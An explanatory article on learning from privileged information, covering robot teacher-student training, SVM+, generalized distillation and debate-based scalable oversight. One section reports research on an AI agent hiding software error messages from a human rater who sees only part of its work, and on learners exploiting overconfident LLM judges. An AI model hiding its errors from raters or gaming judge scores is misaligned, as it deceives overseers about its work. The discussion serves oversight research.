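# What learning from privileged information teaches about overseeing AI with weak signals

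## What is privileged information, and who holds it?

Privileged information is information that helps train a machine-learning system but is not available to the system once it is in use. Walking robots are a clear example. A four-legged robot should step differently on ice than on dry concrete, largely because of friction, which the robot has no good way of measuring. Cameras and laser scanners cannot reliably detect it, according to *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020). A survey of the field, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), calls accurate measurement of friction or payload weight nearly impossible. A simulator already has the friction coefficient, because a person or a random-number generator set it, and the program needs it to calculate how the feet slide.

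In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking controller this way for a robot weighing about 12 kilograms. Their simulator varied the friction coefficient between 0.05 and 4.5 and the payload up to 6 kilograms, and it gave the controller these values in compressed form. The real robot didn't have these values, so a second network estimated their effect from the last half second of movement. This is possible because a joint rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the ground and the load.

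Whether a fact counts as privileged depends only on what the deployed system can observe. If someone built a cheap friction sensor for robot feet, friction would become an ordinary input. The term comes from Vladimir Vapnik's work on classifiers. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with an oncologist's written report, which accompanies a biopsy image during training but isn't available for a new patient's image.

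### The vocabulary

*Training* is the period in which an algorithm adjusts a system's parameters, and *deployment* is the system's use afterwards. The *learner* is the system being trained. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. A robot's actions are joint movements. A language model observes the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

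In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it is doing. Kumar and colleagues used a reward with ten terms, which rose with forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second, and fell with sideways drift, wasted effort, hard footfalls, slipping feet and a few other faults. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

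The *hidden state* is whatever a given party cannot observe directly about the environment. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, give the standard formal version, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the learner receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on that state, and it takes an action $a_t$. Its *history* is everything it has seen and done so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$. (Engineers also say "hidden state" for the internal memory of a neural network, which is a different thing. Louette and colleagues call that "memory" to keep the two apart.)

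Access to the true state during training does not change the training objective. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) formalizes this: the algorithm may use policies that read the state while it is learning, but the objective is still the best policy that acts on history alone, because only such a policy can run at test time.

A history usually narrows the hidden state down without settling it. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given what a party has observed. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be standing on ice or concrete, and that its feet slip on 60% of steps on ice and 10% of steps on concrete. After one slip, Bayes' rule gives the probability of ice as

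$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

and after a second slip, if slips are independent, about 0.97. A few steps have recovered most of what the simulator had from the start. But if feet slipped equally often on both surfaces, slips would leave the belief at one half however far the robot walked. *Decodability* is the term for how well the history pins the hidden state down.

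Many reinforcement-learning systems include a *critic*, which estimates future return and so gives the algorithm a baseline. For example, a language model might earn a reward of 1 for solving a maths problem. If the critic predicted a 60% chance of success, a correct answer exceeds the baseline by 0.4, and the algorithm makes the tokens that led to it more likely. If the critic predicted 95%, the same answer exceeds the baseline by only 0.05. Developers discard the critic after training, so it can take inputs that the policy (here, the language model) will never have.

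*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to match the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It began as a way to compress a large model into a small one. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stress that the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which hold more information per example than the correct answer alone.

Matching probabilities requires some measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

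$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher's input shows that the ground is icy, and it takes a short step with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1. The student's input doesn't show the ice, and it gives each step 0.5. Then the divergence from teacher to student is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. With the student first and the teacher second, it is about 0.51. The gap between the two figures grows as the teacher becomes more certain, so if the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the figures are 0.64 and 1.61. The penalty is heaviest where the student neglects something the teacher does often if the teacher comes first, and where the student does something the teacher almost never does if the student comes first. The order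 matters particularly for privileged teachers, because a model that has access to the hidden state tends to be certain.

### Three jobs that go by the name of teaching

People use "teacher" loosely for a model or person that gives demonstrations, estimates value, or defines the goal. The same teacher can do more than one of these jobs, but each job fails in a different way.

A demonstrator supplies the behaviour itself. In Lee and colleagues' work, the demonstrator is a policy that learned to walk in simulation, with friction coefficients, terrain profile and contact forces among its inputs. A student policy then learned to reproduce its actions from the robot's own joint and motion sensors. This arrangement is still in use. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) trains a privileged teacher and a sensor-only student together for legged robots. People can also demonstrate. *Mapping out the Space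 of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes demonstrations as absolute feedback, often covering a whole episode, and corrections as relative to something the learner has just done.

A value estimator, or critic, predicts how things will turn out, which lets the algorithm tell a good decision from a lucky situation. It never shows the learner an action. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the critic receives the full state of the simulator while the policy receives a camera image.

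The *supervisor* is the person or model whose labels, ratings or rewards define what the learner is trained to do. In robotics the supervisor is easy to overlook, because the researchers write a reward formula and the simulator evaluates it. Kumar and colleagues' reward includes penalties for foot slip and ground impact, which the simulator computes from exact velocities and forces. So in the robot case, the teaching side has more information than the learner in every role it plays.

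If a critic's estimates are poor, learning slows or goes in the wrong direction, but the developers can detect the problem because the reward still measures what they wanted. An error in the reward is worse because the training curves show improvement while the learner gets better at something the developers didn't want. Demonstration falls somewhere between the two. A student that only copies its teacher has no target besides the teacher's outputs, so the teacher also sets the goal, whatever reward it originally learned from.

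The jobs are worth keeping apart even when they draw on the same fact, as a language-model example shows. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trains models on maths problems and, in some runs, gives the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. The reward also depends on that answer. Training still aims at correct answers when the critic doesn't have the reference answer, as in the paper's runs without the privileged input, because the grader still uses it. If the grader didn't have it either, nothing in the run would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

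### Who knows more than whom

With human feedback, the learner can have more information than the supervisor, the reverse of the robot arrangement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that sees the full state of its environment and a human rater who sees only part of it, as when an AI agent installs software and can hide the error messages. In the model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief.

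That gives four arrangements, which differ in who has the extra information and what job that party does.

| Arrangement | Job affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher knows more than student | Demonstrating | Lee and colleagues: the teacher has friction and terrain, the student has the robot's own sensors |
| Critic knows more than policy | Estimating value | *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*: the critic has the simulator's state, the policy has a camera image |
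| Supervisor knows less than learner | Defining the goal | Lang and colleagues: the rater sees part of what the software agent sees |
| Supervisor has extra information for training only | Defining the goal | Qi and colleagues: the grader has a reference answer, the model has only the problem |

One training run can contain several of these at once. For example, the runs in which Qi and colleagues show the critic the answer belong in two rows. A supervisor can also know more than the learner about one thing and less about another. A grader with an answer key, for instance, can tell that the final number is right without knowing whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

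Many tasks have no answer key to give a supervisor. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) contrasts answer checkers, which need a reference answer, with *judges*, language models that can grade answers without one. Judges' scores tend to be overconfident, and the learner can exploit them. The paper proposes a better-calibrated reward that also needs no reference. On 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, this reward still improved the model, though by less than the answer key did. Answer keys are also likely to be scarce for problems this hard.

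The table depends on an accurate account of what the learner will have at deployment. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Yonghyeon Lee (2026) warns against accidentally giving the student a contact label, an exact velocity or a terrain map that the robot won't have. This mistake is easy to make in a simulator, where one line of code can read any variable.

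### Missing facts and missing ability

"Knows less" can mean two things. An *information gap* is a difference in what two parties can observe. A *capability gap* is a difference in what they can work out from the same observations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes gaps in both information and ability in a study of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. It uses two versions of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In one version, the debaters have an article that explains the answer, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. When the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5, plays judge and debaters, they differ only in the information they have. In the other version, there is no article and everyone sees the same question, so when a much smaller model such as Gemma 7B judges,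 the difference is in ability.

Giving the judge the article closes an information gap, but no document would close a capability gap, or at least none that the judge could be relied on to follow. Kenton and colleagues included a condition where the judge had the article, for comparison. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked an article, but the results were mixed on tasks without an information gap. An experiment that hides a text from a competent judge is therefore weak evidence about a judge who could read the text but not understand it.

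For that reason some later work avoids hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose debaters that outscore the model judges on standard benchmarks, and recruited people without expertise in the subjects under debate. This approach counts background knowledge as capability. For example, a debater that knows the history of supersonic aviation can get more out of the same question than a judge who doesn't.

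Papers use these terms differently. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes debaters as having "privileged information" when they can read a text that the judge cannot. This is an information gap, but not privileged information in the sense of the robot case, where the learner itself loses the information at deployment.

Outside experiments, the gaps often occur together. Lang and colleagues expect that as language-model assistants take on more complex work, people will need more and more time to check all of it, so raters will by default see only part of what happened. A rater might be allowed to read every line of a log but have time to read very few, and they wouldn't understand some of the lines.

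Research on *scalable oversight* starts from this position. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a central challenge of the field as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it supervises. Most of the evidence on privileged information comes from the opposite position, where the teacher has a simulator, an answer key or an expert's report. If the roles were exchanged for the walking robot, its feet would measure friction exactly, and the person scoring its gait would have only a blurry video. Some findings about privileged information might apply to that robot unchanged, while others might fail or even reverse, depending on whether they require the teacher to be the better-informed party.

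## How much does training-only information help a classifier?

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as biopsy images into cancerous and healthy. Classification is the simplest setting for privileged information, since the learner makes one decision per input and that decision doesn't affect the next input. The theory also began there. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, set out a framework that Vapnik had earlier called "learning using hidden information". Ordinary training data are pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. Vapnik and Vashist use triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is extra information about that training example. The finished classifier takes $x$ alone, and the goal is still to make as few errors as possible on new inputs.

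*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery. The input $x$ is the information doctors have before the operation, and $x^*$ is the record of complications and of symptoms in the following weeks, which exists only for past patients. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 work, lists more unusual examples. One is telling handwritten 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels, where $x^*$ is a "poetic" description of each digit, converted to 21 numbers for qualities like aggressiveness and stability.

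These examples differ in whether the training-only information adds anything to the original input. A pathologist's report on a biopsy image contains nothing that wasn't in the image, so, as Vapnik and Izmailov point out, no rule based on reports can beat the best possible rule based on images. A complication during surgery is new information, so a predictor that has it can do better than any rule limited to what doctors knew beforehand.

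### Slack, and how SVM+ predicts it

Vapnik and Vashist built their method on the *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. It gives each input a score $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. With labels written as $y = +1$ or $-1$, the algorithm tries to get $y$ times the score up to at least 1 on every training example. The *slack* $\xi$ is the shortfall:

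$$\xi_i = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b)\bigr).$$

A positive example with a score of 2 has no slack. One with a score of 0.3 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, so its slack is 0.7. One with a score of −0.5 is on the wrong side, so its slack is 1.5. The SVM chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$, where shrinking the first term widens the gap between the classes and $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, interpret slack as a measure of difficulty. Examples with a lot of slack are hard, perhaps because the image is ambiguous or someone mislabelled it.

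Knowing in advance which examples are hard can help a great deal. If some available rule makes no errors, a single mistake eliminates a candidate, and a rule with a true error rate of 1% gets through 500 examples without a mistake only 0.7% of the time. If the labels are noisy and even the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, the algorithm has to distinguish a 20% error rate from a 21% one. But over 500 examples, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 1.8 percentage points. With $n$ training examples, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ in the noise-free case but only $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the noisy one.

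Correct slack values would make the noisy problem close to the noise-free one, because they would give the algorithm the size of every exception it should allow. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the difference comes from the number of unknowns. An SVM on noisy data has to estimate one slack per example as well as the boundary, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov also state a theorem, credited to the 2009 paper, for an "Oracle SVM" that receives the slacks of the best available rule. Its excess error over that rule falls as $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

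Ignoring constants, reducing an error term to 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples at the slow rate and 100 at the fast rate, which is the comparison Sharmanska and colleagues make. Vapnik and Izmailov compare 100,000 examples with 320, which corresponds to an error term of about 0.003. Both comparisons concern only the learner's error above that of the best rule of the permitted kind. If that rule is wrong on 20% of new inputs, perfect slack values let the learner reach a 20% error rate with fewer examples, but not go below it.

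Nobody has the true slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information. It replaces each $\xi_i$ with a linear *correcting function* of $x_i^*$ and solves

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,w^*,\,b^*}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\|w\|^2 + \gamma\|w^*\|^2\bigr) + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\langle w^*, x_i^*\rangle + b^*\bigr)$$

subject to $y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) \ge 1 - (\langle w^*, x_i^*\rangle + b^*)$ and $\langle w^*, x_i^*\rangle + b^* \ge 0$ for every example. The algorithm fits the boundary and the correcting function together, and $\gamma$ limits how elaborate the second can be. After training, developers throw $w^*$ and $b^*$ away. For a linear rule on 100-pixel digits with 1,000 training images, an ordinary SVM has 1,101 unknowns: 100 weights, a constant and 1,000 slacks. With the 21-number descriptions as $x^*$, SVM+ has 123.

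SVM+ can exempt an example from the usual standard only if $x^*$ indicates that it should. Suppose a pathologist's report describes a tumour clearly from the slide, but the digital image is blurred. The case is easy in the report and hard in the image, so SVM+ will still train the classifier to get it right. Sharmanska and colleagues state that the method assumes that what is easy or hard in the privileged data is also easy or hard in the original data.

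### What the fast rate depends on

The rate argument requires the correcting function to be simple as well as $x^*$ to be informative. The usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. We denote the VC dimension of the permitted classifiers by $h$ and that of the correcting functions by $h^*$.

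Vapnik and Izmailov's bound for a learned correcting function has two parts. One shrinks quickly, as $(h + h^*)/n$. The other depends on how quickly the correcting function approaches the best one available, and the standard theory gives only $\sqrt{h^*/n}$ for this, so the exponent doesn't change in the standard case. There can still be a gain if $h^*$ is smaller than $h$. For example, if $h$ is 50 and $h^*$ is 2, the slow term drops from $\sqrt{50/n}$ to $\sqrt{2/n}$, which cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 25. That would be very useful, but it is a smaller reduction than going from 10,000 examples to 100.

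The jump to the $1/n$ rate requires the correcting function itself to converge faster than usual. Vapnik and Izmailov leave this to the person who chooses the privileged information, and guess that "a really Intelligent Teacher can indeed do that". (Their "teacher" is whoever supplies $x^*$, such as the pathologist, and need not produce any outputs for a student to copy.) The $1/n$ rate is therefore proved for perfect slacks but only hoped for with real ones. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the rate with the important proviso "under certain conditions".

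### Generalized distillation

SVM+ works for one kind of classifier, and Gavrilov notes that it has four settings to tune where an SVM has two. Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method that works with any. They considered and rejected the obvious approach of predicting $x^*$ from $x$ and feeding the prediction to the classifier, since writing a pathologist's report from an image is probably harder than diagnosing the image. *Generalized distillation* transfers only the teacher's verdicts, in three steps:

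1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^*$.
2. Compute the teacher's *soft label* for each training example, $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$. Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and $T$ is the *temperature*.
3. Train a student $f_s$ on the ordinary inputs to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\bigl(y_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\bigr) + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(s_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

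The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $\ell(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, which is smallest when the student's probabilities $q$ match the target $p$. Raising the temperature $T$ makes the soft labels less confident. If the teacher's scores are 2 for cancer and 0 for healthy, $T = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while $T = 4$ gives 0.62 and 0.38. The *imitation weight* $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the student trains only on the original labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's soft labels.

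Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, using the two terms is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the original label and the teacher's prediction. Suppose someone has wrongly labeled a cancerous image as healthy, and the teacher, working from the report, gives cancer a probability of 0.88. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the student's target is 0.44 cancer and 0.56 healthy, which still favors the wrong answer, but only slightly. This has much the same effect as slack in SVM+, which also reduces the influence of suspicious examples.

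Lopez-Paz and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement of a large teacher and a small student. The teacher should be simple, because a good $x^*$ already makes the classification problem much easier, and a simple model can learn reliably from little data.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain why learning from a teacher should be faster by assuming three rates. A student on its own learns at $1/\sqrt{n}$, a teacher with good privileged information learns at $1/n$, and a student learns from the teacher at $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. Adding the teacher's error to the student's error in copying it gives an overall rate of $1/n^{\alpha}$. The student then gains if $\alpha$ is above ½, provided the teacher is simple and the two approximation errors (the teacher's in fitting the truth, and the student's in fitting the teacher) don't outweigh the student's approximation error when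 it learns alone. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe $\alpha$ is generally above ½ because soft labels carry extra information. That is plausible, but the argument assumes it, and so shows how a speed-up would pass from teacher to student without establishing that there is one.

They then ran four simulations, each with 50 ordinary features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The privileged information and the results differed across the four.

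| Privileged information | Teacher's accuracy | Student with distillation | Student without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Noise-free versions of the noisy input features | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| The three features that determine the label, the same three every time | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| The three features that determine the label, a different three for each example | 96% | 56% | 55% |

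Only the first and third rows show real gains, since the small differences in the other two are within random variation. In both successful cases, $x^*$ contains something the student can learn once and keep, either where the boundary is or which features to use. Clean features, in the second row, don't help because the student's own inputs are noisy and will still be noisy at deployment. In the last row, the three features that matter change from input to input, and a linear rule can't work out which they are. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, since all four teachers score at least 90% but only two help the student.

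### More data and longer training

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran these experiments and argue that researchers in the field have misread their own results. They began by repeating the first simulation with larger training sets. At 200 examples, accuracy was 0.95 with distillation and 0.87 without it. Accuracy without distillation rose to 0.92 at 500 examples, 0.94 at 1,000 and 0.95 at 2,000, where distillation no longer had an advantage.

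Random noise flips about 4.5% of the labels in this simulation, so 0.95 is close to the highest score any classifier could get. Distillation reached that score with a tenth of the data, a large saving of the kind the theory describes. But the privileged information was unusually good. The true boundary has 50 unknown coefficients, so anyone with the exact distances for 50 examples could find it by solving linear equations. Provodin and colleagues reasonably say that such information is improbable in practice.

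Another of the original experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher had the full images of 28 by 28 pixels, the student had versions reduced to 7 by 7, and both trained on 300 or 500 images. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stopped training after 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and reported a significant gain from distillation. Provodin and colleagues found the same gain at around 50 epochs, but it soon disappeared when they kept training all the models. The original comparison also didn't count the teacher's own 50 epochs, which were needed to produce the soft labels. A student trained alone for 100 epochs would have used about as many passes as the teacher and student together.

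They also ran tests on four real datasets, using small neural networks and averaging the results over ten runs. For each dataset, they checked that a teacher with the privileged information did better than a model without it, so there was something to transfer.

| Dataset and task | Privileged information | Without it | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers: will the user buy? | Clicks and additions to the cart | 63.1 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
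| Heart Disease: does the person have it? | Age, income and similar facts | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| NASA-NEO: is the asteroid hazardous? | Some of the asteroid's features | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoker or Drinker | Some of the medical features | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The first two rows give a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give percentage accuracy. Distillation made no useful difference anywhere. TRAM, a method designed mainly to handle unreliable annotators, did no better.

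The shopping data shows why a much better teacher may not improve the student. A click is strong evidence that a purchase will follow, and seeing clicks improves the teacher by ten points. But whether a particular shopper clicks is partly chance, and the deployed model has to predict before any click happens. At best, the student can learn the probability of a purchase given the ordinary features, which it could also learn from the purchase records. Soft labels might help it learn this from fewer examples because they are less noisy than those records, but the advantage shrinks to very little with enough examples.

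### Is the low-data defence good enough?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already written in 2015 that a teacher helps most when data are scarce, and they reported that the MNIST benefit shrank as the sample grew. The learning rates imply the same pattern. With 100 examples, again ignoring constants, the slow and fast error terms are 0.1 and 0.01, so there is a lot to gain. With 100,000 they are about 0.003 and 0.00001, so even a perfect teacher could reduce error by only a third of a percentage point. Three of the four real datasets have roughly 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 records, and the fourth is also described as large, so the theory would predict a null result there. That result is discouraging for companies with large datasets and click records, but it hardly tests the original claim.

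The datasets are a weak test for another reason too. Choosing $x^*$ well matters a great deal in the framework, but for two of the datasets the researchers set aside some of the existing features and treated them as privileged, rather than using an expert's explanations.

The defence does not cover MNIST, however, because the gain went away with longer training even though the dataset had only 300 images. Provodin and colleagues say that researchers often confuse having too little data with having trained too little, and the MNIST experiment looks like a case of this. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also found that distillation with only 300 labelled images didn't help on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It helped only when the teacher also labelled the rest of the 50,000 training images, for which the student had no labels. That is a good use of a privileged teacher, but the student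 mostly gains more labelled data.

Some evidence from realistic small-data problems is more favourable. Sharmanska and colleagues trained object-recognition systems on hundreds of images, using descriptions of the object's attributes, boxes drawn around it or text tags as $x^*$, and reported that privileged information can improve accuracy. They used SVM+ and a related method of their own. Their method first trains a classifier on $x^*$, then sets a lower standard for the image classifier on examples that were hard for the first one. Provodin and colleagues concentrated on distillation and TRAM and didn't rerun these experiments. They concede that privileged information helps in stylized examples with little data, but say that nobody has verified the effect in realistic settings. That claim may be too strong, but privileged information clearly helps in only a few settings, and anyone claiming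 a new one should train the comparison model until it stops improving.

### How complicated can the privileged information be?

The theoretical claims have also become more modest. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, generalized the idea behind SVM+ to other losses. Their method, *privileged empirical risk minimization* (Privileged ERM), builds on ordinary empirical risk minimization, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest training errors. They claimed a much faster learning rate under certain conditions on $x^*$. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in the 2010 analysis and worked out what can be guaranteed without that error.

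In the version Sharoni and Sabato study, the algorithm chooses a classifier that reads $x$ and a filter that reads $x^*$ and marks training examples to ignore. An example adds one to the loss if the classifier gets it wrong or the filter ignores it. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the filter ignores exactly those. The loss is 10, all from ignored examples. Without a filter, the same classifier would make 10 training errors, so the loss would also be 10. Sharoni and Sabato prove that a filter can never bring the loss below the number of training errors that ordinary training would leave. It can only help by making performance on the training set a better guide to performance on new inputs.

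That requires the filter to be easy to learn, since a filter flexible enough to ignore any inconvenient example is no better than an unrestricted set of slacks. Pechyony and Vapnik took the VC dimension of the combined problem to be the sum of the two separate ones. Sharoni and Sabato give a counterexample in which the classifiers and the filters each have dimension $d$ but the combination has dimension $3d$, not $2d$. After correcting the analysis, they show that the guarantee for Privileged ERM can be better than the ordinary one only if the filters' dimension is at most about 2.25 times the classifiers'. Even in the best case they analyse, where the filter ignores only examples that the classifier can't get right, their condition for an improvement requires the filters' dimension to be no larger than the classifiers'. The condition never holds if ordinary training already fits the data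 perfectly.

This rules out guarantees for some of the most natural uses. Sharoni and Sabato's example is a classifier for low-resolution images whose training set includes high-resolution versions from better equipment, much like the MNIST experiment. The problem is that high-resolution images contain too much detail to summarize easily, so a pathologist's short sentence would be a better $x^*$.

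The result compares only worst-case guarantees, so privileged information could still help in practice without a guarantee that it will. It also assumes that the computer can find the rule with the fewest errors, which is often infeasible. People use approximate methods instead, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that a filter might help these methods by removing outliers that distort their results, but they leave this for later work.

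### Potential and realization

When privileged information doesn't improve a classifier, the information may have been useless, or the training method may have failed to use it. Taking a calculation in an appendix by Provodin and colleagues one step further separates these two explanations. The label is the sum of a linear function of the ordinary features, a linear function of the privileged features, and random noise. The two sets of features are independent. Suppose there are 50 ordinary features, 10 privileged ones and 200 examples, and that the privileged part and the noise each have a variance of 1.

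A regression on the ordinary features alone has to treat the privileged part as more noise. By their formula, its expected squared error, beyond what no predictor could avoid, is about 0.67. A student distilled from a teacher with both sets of features does slightly worse, at about 0.70. The teacher has correctly separated the two parts, but its predictions add them together again, and the student, which has only the ordinary features, is back with the same scatter. Yet the teacher's own coefficients for the ordinary features are far more accurate. If the developers kept those and deleted the rest, the error would be about 0.36. So the privileged information could have cut the error nearly in half, and distillation lost all of the benefit. (Deleting the privileged part works here because it averages to zero whatever the ordinary features are. In general one would have to average over the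 missing information.)

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*. The *potential* of privileged information is how much better a predictor performs when it has $x^*$ in both training and deployment than when it never has it. *Realization* is how much of that advantage remains after the predictor is converted into one that uses $x$ alone. They call the conversion rule the deployment map. For SVM+ and generalized distillation, the map keeps the part of the trained model that uses $x$ and discards the part that uses $x^*$.

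Their analysis uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a weighted mixture of rules. The weights start from a *prior* distribution $\pi$, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Training multiplies each rule's weight by $e^{-\beta r(h)}$, where $r(h)$ is the rule's average loss on the training set and $\beta$ sets how heavily the data count. The average of this factor over the prior is large if many of the rules that seemed plausible beforehand fit the data well. Bokov and colleagues compare the logarithm of this average with and without privileged information, using stars for the versions that have it:

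$$\Delta Z = \ln \mathbb{E}_{h^*\sim\pi^*}\bigl[e^{-\beta r^*(h^*)}\bigr] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\bigl[e^{-\beta r(h)}\bigr].$$

Suppose the prior covers 1,000 equally plausible rules, and each one either fits perfectly or fits so badly that its factor is practically zero. If 10 rules fit without $x^*$ and 100 fit with it, perhaps because $x^*$ accounts for some odd labels, then $\Delta Z = \ln(0.1/0.01) \approx 2.3$. A positive value means the predictor with permanent access to $x^*$ has the tighter error bound. The deployed predictor has a tighter bound than one trained without $x^*$ if $\Delta Z$ exceeds $\beta$ times the rise in training loss when the deployment map removes $x^*$. Developers could in principle compute both quantities from training data before choosing a model. A tighter upper bound doesn't prove a lower error, and Bokov and colleagues give a separate, stricter condition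 for that.

The researchers tested $\Delta Z$ on two synthetic problems. In the first, a model had to estimate the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was which cluster each point came from. As they varied the overlap, $\Delta Z$ rose and fell with the improvement on test data, with a correlation of 0.91. The second was a classification task with 50 training points and a circular boundary, where labels near the boundary were unreliable. $x^*$ was a noisy measurement of each point's distance from the boundary, and the model used it to give less weight to the unreliable labels. When the researchers made the measurement noisier, $\Delta Z$ and the gain in accuracy fell together and approached zero.

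Both tests use small samples and well-chosen privileged information, so their gains agree with the earlier evidence. The new result is that $\Delta Z$, which is computed from the training data, tracked those gains. However, the theorems require a loss function with an upper limit, and the ones in these tests have none, so Bokov and colleagues use $\Delta Z$ only as a diagnostic. In both tests, the model also has the same parameters with and without $x^*$, and the deployment map leaves them unchanged. The experiments therefore test potential much more than realization, and they don't include a case like the distilled regression, where the conversion destroys the gain. Bokov and colleagues also warn that the averages in $\Delta Z$ may be difficult to compute for large models.

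## How does a robot learn from a teacher that sees more?

Privileged information has done more for robots than for classifiers. *SOLO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, calls it "a standard recipe for legged locomotion". Robots have benefited more even though their mistakes affect the situations they face next, while a classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image it receives. When a walking robot puts a foot down badly, its body tilts, and the controller has to choose the next step from a posture it may never have practised.

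The recipe has two stages:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its policy, $\pi_T(a_t \mid o_t, x_t)$, takes the sensor readings $o_t$ that the real robot will have, plus privileged information $x_t$ such as friction and terrain height.
2. Stop training the teacher and train a student, $\pi_S(a_t \mid h_t)$, which takes only the recent history of sensor readings. At every simulated step, the program computes the teacher's action from the full state and adjusts the student to bring its own action closer. In the basic version, this stage uses no reward.

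Only the student runs on the real robot.

### Learning to act and learning to see

Developers could skip the teacher and train the student by reinforcement learning on its own sensors. The student would then have to learn what a sudden jerk in the knee joint means while also learning what to do on ice. Detecting ice earns no reward until the robot responds to it correctly, and the robot can't use a good response until it can tell when it is on ice. A fall doesn't show which of the two skills was missing. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-stage approach as separating learning to act from learning to see.

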